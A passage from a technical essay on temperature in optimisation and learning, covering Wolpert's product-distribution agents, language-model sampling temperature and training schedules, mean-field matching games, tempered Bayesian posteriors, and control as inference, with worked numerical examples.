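Wolpert and colleagues treat simulated annealing as a way of minimising L while raising β, with random samples from the distribution q standing in for q itself. Their own method adjusts the probabilities directly. Macready and Wolpert (2018), in *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations*, argue that this allows more efficient descent than the accept-or-reject sampling of simulated annealing. They restrict q to simple families of distributions to keep the calculation manageable, and concede that an algorithm tailored to a narrow class of problems will usually do better.

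The variance also indicates how far β can move in each stage. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the Boltzmann distributions at β and β + δ is about δ² Var(G)/2. Keeping this divergence about the same at every step requires δ to be proportional to 1/√Var(G). With the ten options, steps near β = 3 can be more than three times as long as those near β = 1.10.

*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* arrives at a similar rule by minimising the thermodynamic "excess work" of changing the temperature too fast. For tasks with many steps, its algorithm raises β more slowly when rewards vary a lot and when those variations persist over time. On a simulated humanoid robot, the algorithm outperformed the automatic tuning of soft actor-critic, which adjusts T to keep the entropy near a target. The automatic tuning lowered T quickly, making the robot's behaviour almost deterministic,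 and later had to raise T again.

The direction in which β changes during training also matters. *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) trains generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes in proportion to a reward, on a range of temperatures. Moving β from low to high worked better than drawing it from a fixed range. Moving it from high to low gave fast early progress, but efficiency then dropped sharply.

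### The temperature setting of a language model

Language models also have a sampling temperature τ, which users can often set. A model writes an answer token by token, giving every possible next token a score called a logit. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/τ), so a low τ makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Changing τ does not alter the model's weights, whereas T is part of the training objective and determines which distribution the weights should produce.

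A developer can use one temperature without the other. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so the objective has no reference-model temperature T. The developers still adjusted τ throughout training to vary the answers the model learned from. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two temperatures in a different setting. Its agent collects data with a softened copy of its policy, whose extra temperature starts high and falls to 1, while the objective and its optimum stay the same.

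The two temperatures interact, though. If a learner has reached the Boltzmann distribution for a single choice at inverse temperature β, sampling at τ gives the Boltzmann distribution at β/τ. The learner can therefore behave differently in use than in training if τ changes. In the version of GRPO that Dang and colleagues describe, the objective applies to the distribution after the logits are divided by τ. Suppose a developer trained the ten-option learner this way at τ = 2, with an entropy bonus, until it picked the good option 45% of the time. A user who then sampled at τ = 1 would get the good option 86% of the time.

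With a reference model, lowering τ has a different effect from lowering T, because it sharpens the reference as well as the effect of the reward. The earlier reference gives the good option a probability of 0.01 and each bad one 0.11. Training at T = 1 raises the good option to 0.07, and training at T = 0.5 raises it to 0.36. But sampling the T = 1 model at τ = 0.5 lowers the good option from 0.07 to 0.05, because each bad option is still more likely than the good one and sharpening widens that gap.

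### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

Sampling temperature acts on one token at a time, while the training objective usually scores whole answers. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B only one. Each of the ten answers beginning with A then has probability 0.06, and the one beginning with B has probability 0.40.

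A temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities before normalising them. If it is applied to each token, A gets a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so A has a probability of 69%. If it is applied to whole answers, each of the ten answers beginning with A gets a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, which totals 0.036, and the one answer beginning with B gets 0.16, so B has a probability of 82%.

| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
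|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 on each token | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.5 on whole answers | 18% | 82% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ in general and call the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. Sharpening each token adds up the probabilities of all continuations and then raises the total to a power, here 2. Sharpening whole answers raises each answer's probability to that power before adding. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalisation, which happens at every token when sharpening tokens but only once, over complete answers, when sharpening whole answers. If A and B each had ten equally likely continuations, both methods would give A 69%.

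Only the whole-answer version is a Boltzmann distribution in which each answer x has energy −log π0(x), where π0 is the model before sharpening. A temperature of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2. The same distribution is also the optimum for training with reward log π0(x) and a KL penalty against π0 with coefficient T = 1, since π0(x) exp(log π0(x)) = π0(x)².

Karan and Du argue that whole-answer sharpening helps with reasoning because it avoids early tokens that look likely but lead only to unlikely answers. Lowering the sampling temperature takes little computation because it ignores the continuations. Whole-answer sharpening is much harder, since normalising it exactly requires a sum over every possible answer, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers do not match the target distribution at realistic budgets.

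### Adapting the sampling temperature during training

The sampling temperature also affects what a model can learn from its own answers. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO's normalised scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen more often as training concentrates the model on fewer answers. A higher τ makes the answers more varied again, but it also produces more bad ones.

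Developers have usually set τ by trial and error. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), on a model for mathematics and coding, reports that τ = 0.6 left too little exploration, while τ = 1.0 gave low initial rewards and slowed learning. As a rule of thumb, it recommends choosing τ so that token entropy, measured after applying τ, stays around 0.3. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a temperature above 0.6 gave lower rewards than 0.6 at first but higher rewards later, so early tests can be misleading. High temperatures also helped late in training. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) notes that the ranking of temperatures can flip as training progresses, and its method generates answers to each prompt at several temperatures at once.

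The GLM-4.5 developers raised τ whenever the average reward levelled off, which is the reverse of annealing. The model's distribution narrows during training, so a constant τ gives less and less variety. To limit the noise from a higher τ, the developers tested a range of temperatures on separate validation problems and chose the highest one that kept performance within 1% of the best.

Dang and colleagues instead use the rewards to choose among ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Their method calculates how likely each sampled answer would have been at each temperature, then favours temperatures that make above-average answers likelier. It doesn't need to sample extra answers. The log-probability of a fixed answer has at most one peak as a function of 1/τ, because the variance formula shows that its second derivative is minus a sum of variances. The chosen temperature started at around 1.3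 and gradually fell. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, against 42.6% for the best fixed temperature and 42.8% for a steady rise from 0.9 to 1.5. These margins are small. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested this method on two models, and its average accuracy was lower than that of a fixed τ of 1.2 on both (38.8% against 39.6% on the larger one). The paper's own method chooses a temperature for each token. A small network takes the language model's internal state as input and determines whether to change τ and, if so, to what value. This method's average accuracy on the larger model was 40.9%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight tries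 rose more, from 68.2% with the fixed temperature to 73.5%. The network learned to use higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic and final answers.

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature to measure whether exploration helps. For each prompt, the model writes some answers at a low temperature and some at a high one, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average for all of them. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, with an average reward of 0.25 at the low temperature and 0.50 at the high one. The combined average is 0.375, so the high-temperature answers score 0.125 above it on average, before scaling. The model learns only from the high-temperature answers, with more weight on tokens whose probabilities change most between the two temperatures. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way averaged 70.2%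 accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, against 68.6% for the best of five other training methods.

Training can also build a higher temperature into a model's weights. *Internalize the Temperature* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took models whose answers had become nearly deterministic during reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate their own token probabilities at τ = 1.2, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This "reheating" made the probabilities more even but left the ten most likely tokens at each position almost unchanged in a small test model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 34.3% without reheating, 35.9% when the researchers only raised the sampling temperature to 1.2, and 36.6% with reheating, so the simpler change gave most of the gain. A schedule modelled on Dang and colleagues' method reached 34.7%. In both of these later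 papers, a constant τ of 1.2 beat the learned schedule, although each team was testing that schedule as a rival to its own method.

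## Learners that can only approximate the distribution

The proofs so far require a learner that can adopt any distribution over outcomes, but most learners are more restricted. A neural network can produce only the distributions that correspond to some setting of its weights, and agents that choose without communicating cannot correlate their choices.

The identity L(q) = KL(q‖p) − log Z still holds for a restricted learner, so minimizing L over the available distributions still minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the Boltzmann distribution. However, the optimum may no longer be unique. The uniqueness proof relied on averaging two tied distributions, and a restricted learner may be unable to represent that average. For example, two independent agents can both always pick A or both always pick B, but they cannot both pick A half the time and both pick B the other half, because their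 choices would then be correlated.

### The coupled equations

In the setting of Wolpert and colleagues, each agent i draws its move x_i from its own distribution q_i, and the joint distribution q(x) is the product of the q_i. The theory is therefore called product-distribution theory, though it was later called probability collectives. Physicists call the best approximation by such a product a mean-field approximation, and statisticians use it in variational inference.

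To find the minimum of L, fix the behaviour of every agent except i. Let E[G | x_i] be the average cost when agent i makes the move x_i and the others draw theirs at random. The entropy of a product distribution is the sum of the agents' entropies, so, as a function of q_i alone,

L = β Σ q_i(x_i) E[G | x_i] − S(q_i) + constant.

This is the original problem with E[G | x_i] as the cost, and it has the same solution:

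q_i(x_i) ∝ exp(−βE[G | x_i]).

Each agent therefore follows a Boltzmann distribution over its own moves. The equations are coupled because each agent's average costs depend on what the others do.

Wolpert and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a solution exists, as Nash had done for equilibria in games. The theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. Here the points are lists of all the agents' probabilities, and the map replaces each agent's probabilities with its best reply to the others. When the agents share a cost, a solution also exists for a simpler reason. L is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so it has a minimum, and at a minimum no agent can lower L by changing its own distribution.

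The uniform distribution solves the coupled equations only if, for each agent, every move has the same average cost when the other agents choose evenly. Most cost functions don't meet this condition, so Wolpert and colleagues' remark that the uniform distribution is a solution is wrong for most cost functions. A lone agent with the ten options is a counterexample, since its only solution is the Boltzmann distribution.

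### Two agents that have to match

Suppose two agents each pick A or B, with G = 0 if the choices match and G = 1 if they do not. Let agent 1 pick A with probability (1 + t₁)/2 and agent 2 with probability (1 + t₂)/2, so that a bias t of 1 means always A, −1 means always B and 0 means an even choice. If agent 1 picks A, its average cost is the probability that agent 2 picks B, (1 − t₂)/2. If it picks B, the average cost is (1 + t₂)/2. The difference is t₂, so agent 1's odds of picking A are exp(βt₂), which gives

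t₁ = tanh(βt₂/2), and likewise t₂ = tanh(βt₁/2).

Because tanh is increasing, if t₁ were larger than t₂, the equations would make t₂ larger than t₁, a contradiction. The two biases must therefore be equal, and the equations reduce to t = tanh(βt/2).

An even choice, t = 0, always solves this equation. Near zero the right-hand side is about βt/2, so other solutions exist only if β is above 2. There are then two more, one with both agents leaning towards A and one with both leaning towards B.

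If both agents have a small bias t, they mismatch with probability (1 − t²)/2, so the bias lowers βE[G] by βt²/2. It also lowers each agent's entropy by about t²/2, which adds about t² to L. The bias therefore lowers L overall only if β is above the threshold of 2. Above that threshold, the even choice is a saddle point, from which L falls if both agents lean the same way and rises if they lean in opposite ways.

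| β | Mismatches under the Boltzmann target | Mismatches by the best independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% |

At β = 3 the bias is 0.86, so each agent picks its favoured option 93% of the time. This gives L = −0.12, compared with 0.11 when both options are equally likely and −0.74 for the target. The average of the two leaning solutions would have L = −0.69, nearly as good as the target, but independent agents cannot produce it.

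*Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference* (Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2020) analyses the same game as a physical model of two magnetic spins. Its β is half of the one used here, so its threshold is 1. The paper proves that the even choice attracts the agents from every starting point when its β is at most 1, and repels them when β is larger.

Wolpert and colleagues give a general recipe for games with several minima. If relabelling every agent's moves leaves G unchanged, as swapping A and B does here, the same relabelling turns any minimum into another one. Games without this symmetry can also have several minima. In an example from Macready and Wolpert, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and G is 0 for the joint move (0, 0), 2 for (1, 1), 18 for (0, 1) and 25 for (1, 0). At T = 7 there is one minimum where both agents mostly choose 0, with an expected G of about 2.6, and a worse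 one where both mostly choose 1, with an expected G of about 5.6. Neither agent can improve on the worse minimum by changing its own strategy alone.

### Reverse and forward divergence

A designer could instead look for the independent agents with the smallest forward divergence, KL(p‖q). For a product distribution,

KL(p‖q) = −Σᵢ Σ p_i(x_i) log q_i(x_i) − S(p),

where p_i is the distribution of agent i's move under the target. Each agent has its own term, which is smallest when q_i = p_i. The forward problem therefore has one solution, in which every agent copies its own frequencies from the target and ignores the others. In the matching game the target picks A and B equally often for each agent, so the forward solution is an even choice at every β. Even when β is so large that the target almost never mismatches, these agents mismatch half the time.

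| Independent agents at β = 3 | Mismatches | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lean towards A | 13% | 0.63 | 1.84 |
| Both choose evenly | 50% | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The two divergences rank these solutions in opposite orders because they average over different outcomes. The reverse divergence averages log(q/p) over what the learner produces, so frequent mismatches increase it a lot, while a match the learner rarely produces adds little. The forward divergence averages log(p/q) over what the target produces, and the target produces "both B" 48% of the time. Agents that lean towards A produce it only 0.5% of the time, which makes the forward divergence large.

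Researchers often call the reverse divergence "mode-seeking" and the forward one "mass-covering" (Macready and Wolpert call them exclusive and inclusive). The labels fit at β = 3, where the reverse solution puts 86% of its probability on one of the target's two peaks and the forward solution covers both. But to cover both, the forward solution also puts 50% of its probability on mismatches, which have a probability of 5% under the target.

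At β = 2 the first label is inaccurate. The target has two clear peaks, with 88% of its probability on matches, but the reverse solution is the even choice, which favors neither peak. Both divergences give the same solution at every β up to 2.

The first label also fails if the agents can see a shared coin. If heads means "lean towards A" and tails means "lean towards B", with a bias whose square is tanh(β/2), the joint distribution is exactly the Boltzmann distribution. At β = 3, each agent follows the coin about 98% of the time. The reverse divergence is zero, and both peaks have equal probability. Losing a peak therefore requires both the reverse divergence and a learner that cannot represent the two peaks together.

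Wolpert and colleagues mention an argument for the forward divergence, which is that an approximation should give high likelihood to data from the target. This makes sense if someone needs each agent's frequencies to be right. A designer who wants low cost has little use for it in the matching game. The forward solution is also harder to compute, because it requires averages under the target, whereas the reverse one needs only averages under the learner's own distribution. (One sentence of the 2004 paper swaps its names for the two divergences, but the formulas are clear.)

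### Descending L, and the noise in it

Wolpert and colleagues have each agent reduce L by small steps. For each move j, agent i calculates

u_i(j) = βE[G | x_i = j] + log q_i(j),

subtracts the average of u_i over its moves, so that its probabilities still add to one, and shifts its probabilities a little in the opposite direction. Moves with an above-average u_i lose probability. As in the unrestricted problem, u_i is the same for every move at a solution, and every minimum gives every joint move some probability.

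Agents can also jump straight to their best replies. If they take turns, no jump can raise L. If they all jump at once, each reacts to behaviour that the others are abandoning, which Macready and Wolpert call thrashing. In the matching game, Plummer and colleagues prove that taking turns always leads to a solution, and that above the threshold simultaneous jumps can cycle forever, with one agent leaning towards A and the other towards B, and then both switching. At β = 3, agents in this cycle mismatch 87% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Besides taking turns, Macready and Wolpert suggest several remedies, such as moving only part of the way to the best reply or averaging each move's cost over past rounds.

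An agent often cannot calculate E[G | x_i = j], because it does not know G or what the other agents are doing. The agents can instead estimate it by sampling. They make a block of joint moves and observe the resulting costs, and each agent averages the costs from the times it made move j. All the agents can use the same block, however many there are. But the estimates are noisy, because every other agent's random choices also affect G.

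Suppose 100 agents form 50 pairs that play the matching game, and G is the total number of mismatched pairs. If every agent chooses each option with equal probability, the variance of G is 12.5, and each pair contributes only 0.25 of that. An agent's choice doesn't affect the other 49 pairs, so if it subtracts their mismatches from G, it needs a fiftieth as many samples for the same accuracy.

This works in general because an agent needs only the differences in average G between its moves, and subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on its own move leaves those differences unchanged. Macready and Wolpert call the result a difference utility and derive the version with the least variance for gradient descent. A version that is easier to compute subtracts what G would have been if the agent had made some fixed move instead. Both versions require someone to know enough about G to calculate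 its value for moves that the agents did not make.

A block of samples can also miss a rare move entirely. At β = 3, each agent in the matching game makes its less favoured move 7% of the time, so a block of 20 samples has about a one in four chance of containing none. Wolpert and colleagues propose forcing a few samples of any missing move. They also reuse earlier blocks with exponentially declining weights. This allows much shorter blocks, but the old samples reflect how the other agents used to behave.

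### Agents of limited rationality

The coupled equations also describe players in a game. Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, gives each player i its own cost g_i and β_i. The player makes move x_i with probability proportional to exp(−β_i E[g_i | x_i]). As every β_i goes to infinity, the solutions approach Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Wolpert therefore treats β_i as a measure of rationality. In the matching game, a fully rational agent would always pick A if its partner was more likely to pick A, but at β = 3 these agents still pick B 7% of the time.

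Wolpert offers two justifications. The first applies Jaynes's argument to an outside observer who knows a player's expected cost and the other players' strategies. The second interprets the entropy term as a penalty on computation. Since L averages β_i g_i(x) + log q_i(x_i), a player of limited rationality behaves like a fully rational one with log q_i(x_i) added to its objective, a term that is larger on average for a sharply peaked strategy. This interpretation is loose, because a player that always picks the first option on the list computes almost nothing, yet its strategy has the lowest possible entropy.

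Economists already had the same equations. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe quantal response equilibrium as the standard extension of Nash equilibrium to players of limited rationality, and credit it to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). In the form they use, each player chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the move's average reward given what the others do. If all players have the same temperature T and the same reward r = −G, these are the coupled equations of Wolpert and colleagues.

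When players have different rewards, there is usually no single function that they all minimise, but potential games are an exception. In these games, when one player alone changes its move, a function Φ of the joint move rises or falls in proportion to the change in that player's reward. Leonardos and Piliouras study a learning rule that shifts each player towards moves with above-average rewards and pulls it back towards an even choice. They prove that in a potential game this rule keeps raising the sum of Φ's expected value and each player's entropy times its temperature, until the players reach a quantal response equilibrium. With a shared cost and a shared temperature, Φ is −G and the sum is −T·L, so the players descend L.

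This result helps explain when annealing works for several agents. In the game Stag Hunt, two players get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Leonardos and Piliouras started the players near the stag outcome, raised the temperature and lowered it again to zero. The players ended up hunting hare and stayed there, with half their former reward. In another game with two matching outcomes, the same cycle moved players to the better one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both the gain and the loss from such a cycle can be arbitrarily large.

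The loss in Stag Hunt occurs because Φ does not measure the players' total reward. A player gains 1 by switching from hare to stag when the partner hunts stag, but 1.5 by switching from stag to hare when the partner hunts hare. Φ is therefore higher when both hunt hare, and the players did reach its maximum. Agents with a shared cost avoid this mismatch because −G is both the potential and what the designer cares about, but they can still get stuck in a poor minimum. Annealing can help with that. Leonardos and Piliouras tested it in a random potential game with ten moves per player, starting runs from 100 different points. At low temperature the runs settled on various local optima, but after one cycle of heating and cooling, all of them had reached the best one. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single game.

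### Experiments with collectives

Macready and Wolpert tested the approach on satisfiability problems, which require setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names three variables and fails for only one combination of their values. The method assigns an independent agent to each variable, so the probability that a clause fails is the product of three probabilities, and the agents can calculate their average costs exactly. After each descent, the algorithm increases the weight of each clause in proportion to its probability of failing. These increases scale up the costs, which works as automatic annealing.

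On a problem with 100 variables and 430 clauses, close to the ratio at which such problems are hardest, the agents found a solution. Macready and Wolpert then looked for several solutions at once, which a single set of independent agents handles badly. If each agent keeps every value that occurs in some solution, the set also produces combinations that solve nothing, like the forward-divergence agents in the matching game. So they used several sets of agents, plus a supervisor that picks at random which set acts. The supervisor plays the part of the shared coin. The entropy of the overall mixture is higher when the sets behave differently, and this pushes them towards different solutions. (The algorithm uses a simpler lower bound on that effect, because the exact term would require much more communication.)

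Macready and Wolpert removed 50 of the 1,065 clauses from a 250-variable problem so that it had several solutions, then ran four sets on it. After 8,000 steps, three sets had found different solutions and the fourth had found a setting that broke one clause. In a second kind of problem, the function to minimize was an average of 300 random terms, each depending on three of 300 binary variables. Five sets ended on different settings, and the closest two differed in 12 variables. The pressure to differ weakened as the temperature fell, and at zero temperature all the sets could choose the same best setting.

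These experiments show that the descent and the mixtures can work, but give little evidence of how well. Macready and Wolpert call the examples illustrative and don't compare their methods with any other algorithm. They also calculated every average cost exactly, so the experiments did not test the sampling methods that agents would need if they didn't know G.

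## The same objective as Bayesian inference

Statisticians minimise the same objective when they work out what to believe. Let h be a hypothesis and π0(h) its probability before any data arrive, which statisticians call the prior. The likelihood P(D|h) is the probability of the data D if h is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h after seeing the data, the posterior:

P(h|D) = π0(h) P(D|h) / P(D).

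If we write P(D|h) as exp(log P(D|h)), the posterior has the form of a tilted distribution. The prior is the reference model, the cost is G(h) = −log P(D|h), and the temperature is 1. The partition function Z is the evidence P(D), the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

Suppose a coin is fair with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands heads 80% of the time. Three tosses give three heads. The likelihood is 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the biased one, so the negative log-likelihoods are 2.08 and 0.67. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives weights of 0.1125 and 0.0512. The evidence is their sum, 0.164, and the probability that the coin is biased rises from 10% to 31%.

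With this cost, the quantity to minimise is

L(q) = E_q[−log P(D|h)] + KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖posterior) − log P(D).

−L(q) therefore never exceeds log P(D), so statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. Variational inference maximises it over whatever distributions a computer can handle. In the coin example, ignoring the tosses and keeping the prior as q gives a bound of −1.94, compared with a log evidence of −1.81. The gap of 0.13 is the divergence of the prior from the posterior.

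### Posteriors at other temperatures

Bayes' rule fixes the temperature T at 1, but statisticians sometimes use other values. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/T and leaves the prior unchanged. At T = 0.5 every toss counts twice, and the probability that the coin is biased rises from 31% to 65%. At T = 2 every toss counts half, and the probability falls to 18%.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) distinguishes this from a cold posterior, which raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, the cold posterior gives the biased coin a probability of only 17%, because the prior odds against it are also squared, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The same temperature can therefore raise or lower a belief, depending on whether the prior is also raised to the power 1/T.

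A T above 1 makes sense when the model of the data may be wrong. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes a method that conditions on the data being a perturbed version of what the model produces. With a suitable prior on the size of the perturbation and enough data, the result is approximately a tempered posterior.

The case for a T below 1 is mostly empirical. Bayesian neural networks often predict better at these temperatures, although theory suggests that T = 1 should predict best. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning on small arcade games, where scores were higher at lower temperatures. One possible cause is that the learner cannot represent the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* shows that an approximation that treats parameters as independent can make predictions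 too uncertain, and that in its Gaussian examples a suitable T below 1 restores the exact Bayesian predictions.

### An event called "optimal"

In the coin example, the cost came from a likelihood. A designer who starts with a reward has no likelihood, so in an approach called control as inference, the designer invents one. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account.

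It starts with a prior over whole histories x, each a sequence of states and actions. The world's own odds determine how states follow from actions, and the actions follow a reference policy, usually an even choice. Next comes an extra yes-or-no variable at each step, which Levine calls optimality. Its probability of being "yes" is exp(r/T), where r is the reward at that step. The designer then treats "yes at every step" as something observed and applies Bayes' rule:

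P(x | optimal) ∝ P(x) exp(total reward of x / T).

Finally, the agent acts by drawing each action from this posterior, given its current state.

With the ten options, this amounts to repeatedly picking an option uniformly at random and keeping each pick with probability exp(r), where r = −G. This keeps every good pick and 13.5% of the bad ones, or 22% of all picks. Of the picks kept, 45% are good, the same share as in the Boltzmann distribution at T = 1.

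A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive. Levine ensures this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) similarly subtracts a baseline. Subtracting a further 5 from the total reward of every history would make the "optimal" event 148 times less likely without changing the posterior, so the event's probability means nothing on its own. Only the ratios between its probabilities under different histories matter, and the designer sets those by choosing T. Levine concedes that the exponential may at first look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and justifies it by the posterior it produces.

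### Language-model training as inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this to language models. Training on expected reward alone has a degenerate solution, in which the model always writes the highest-scoring text. The objective itself is flawed, since this solution remains even if the reward is perfect and the model explores every text. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training is then variational inference, because it minimises the reverse KL divergence from this posterior.

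In one of their examples, the reward is a real log-likelihood. If r(x) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at T = 1 the target is the original model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. At T = 0.5, it is the distribution given that two independent judgements of the text are both "inoffensive".

Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it. Training can fail because the target was wrong or because the model did not reach it, and the two failures need different remedies. They also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this task. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, while a method outside reinforcement learning that minimises the forward divergence gets comparable results.

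The equivalence is exact, but this conclusion is less secure. As the paper acknowledges, the same objective is also ordinary reward maximisation with T log(π0(x)/q(x)) added to the reward. The paper objects that reinforcement learning gives no reason to add this term. Bayes' rule does, but only if we already accept exp(r/T) as a likelihood.

The paper also acknowledges that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing training settings and does not yet explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from π0. The variance formula may explain this for small β. Tilting π0 raises the expected reward by about β Var(r) and the divergence by about β² Var(r)/2, so the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence. However, this relationship holds for the ideal solutions at different β, while the experiments followed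 models during training.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, go further and treat penalised training as a way to condition a model on an observation, so that it predicts what the world would look like if the observation were true. They doubt that this is the best description of training on human feedback. Conditioning can also have odd side effects. If a model has detailed information about a person and is told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, where he grew up, it might infer that there has been an earthquake.

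### Conditioning on luck

A similar side effect causes trouble when an agent's rewards depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 10 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 1. Let T = 1 and the prior probabilities of the two options be equal.

The sure option gets weight e² ≈ 7.4. The gamble gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 ≈ 2,204, so its probability under exact conditioning is 99.7%. Conditioning on "optimal" also changes the gamble's odds, so under this posterior it wins 99.96% of the time. The real gamble still wins 10% of the time, so the agent earns about 1.00 on average, half of what the sure option pays.

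If the gamble's chance of paying off stays at 10%, each option's weight depends on its expected reward. The gamble has weight e¹ and the sure option has weight e², so the agent gambles 27% of the time.

| Temperature T | Gambles under exact conditioning | Gambles with the odds held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% |
| 2 | 85% | 38% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 27% |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 12% |

Lowering the temperature T makes exact conditioning worse. As T approaches zero, exact conditioning picks the action with the highest possible reward, however unlikely that reward is.

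This happens largely because the exponential, at T = 1, makes a reward of 10 count about 3,000 times as much as a reward of 2. If the invented event instead had probability r/10, conditioning on it would pick the gamble only a third of the time. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) analyses agents that imitate the actions in their own successful runs, where success is a real yes-or-no event. Those runs include lucky draws that the agent cannot reproduce, but Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate, though the improvement can be tiny. For example, if two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by choosing each equally often, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

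This guarantee does not extend to conditioning on a particular score. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies agents that learn from recorded runs which action usually precedes a requested total reward. In its example, one action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent asked for a reward of 1 takes the bad gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data does not help, because the failed gambles never appear among the runs that earned 1. The paper instead groups runs so that a run's group is independent of chance events, then conditions on the group's average reward. This raised the best score in the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81, where the maximum possible was 1.

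### Holding the world's odds fixed

Levine's repair allows the inference to change only the policy. It considers distributions over histories of the form

q(x) = (the world's own odds) × (the agent's action probabilities),

and picks the one with the smallest reverse divergence from the posterior. The world's odds appear in both q and P, so they cancel, leaving expected reward plus T times the entropy of the actions. For the single choice above, this gives the 27%. With many steps, it gives the "soft" value functions of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the reason for the restriction: conditioning on a good outcome should not change beliefs about chance events.

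Making this repair means accepting that the desired policy is not the posterior. Variational inference normally approximates an exact answer that is too hard to compute. In the gamble, the exact answer takes one line of arithmetic, and the designer rejects it. The repaired policy is far from that answer, since the log evidence is 7.0 and the best available bound is 1.6, which leaves a divergence of 5.4. The restriction adds a fact that the original model left out: the agent controls its actions but not random outcomes. Levine calls the step "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the usual framework, before recasting it as variational inference.

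Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a distinct type of inference that matches none of the standard types when the world is random. Their formulation has a separate parameter for risk appetite. Exact conditioning ties that parameter to 1/T, so an agent that randomises less must also seek more risk, as in the table. On 5,000 small artificial planning problems, their approximate version of planning inference beat the standard types when the world was very random, but some standard types did better when it was nearly deterministic.

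A language model writing a single answer does not face this problem, because the token it chooses is always the one added to the text. The problem returns when the model acts through tools whose results vary. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument of Korbak and colleagues to such agents and includes the environment's behaviour in the prior, so its posterior also favours lucky results. The method runs several copies of the agent and duplicates the promising ones. This is reasonable in a simulated shop, where a lucky run has really happened and the others can be discarded, but the surviving runs would be a misleading forecast of what one more run will achieve.

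### What "optimal" leaves out

Even when nothing is random, the event called "optimal" may not match an agent's belief about which action is best. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a simple example. One action gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1.

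Each of the first two actions has a 50% chance of being the best, and the others have none. Control as inference instead sets action probabilities from expected rewards. With ten actions, T = 1 and a reward of 0.9 for each of the other eight, it gives the uncertain action a probability of 4% and those eight a combined 84%, although none of them can be the best. The agent is therefore slow to try the uncertain action, the only one it can learn from.

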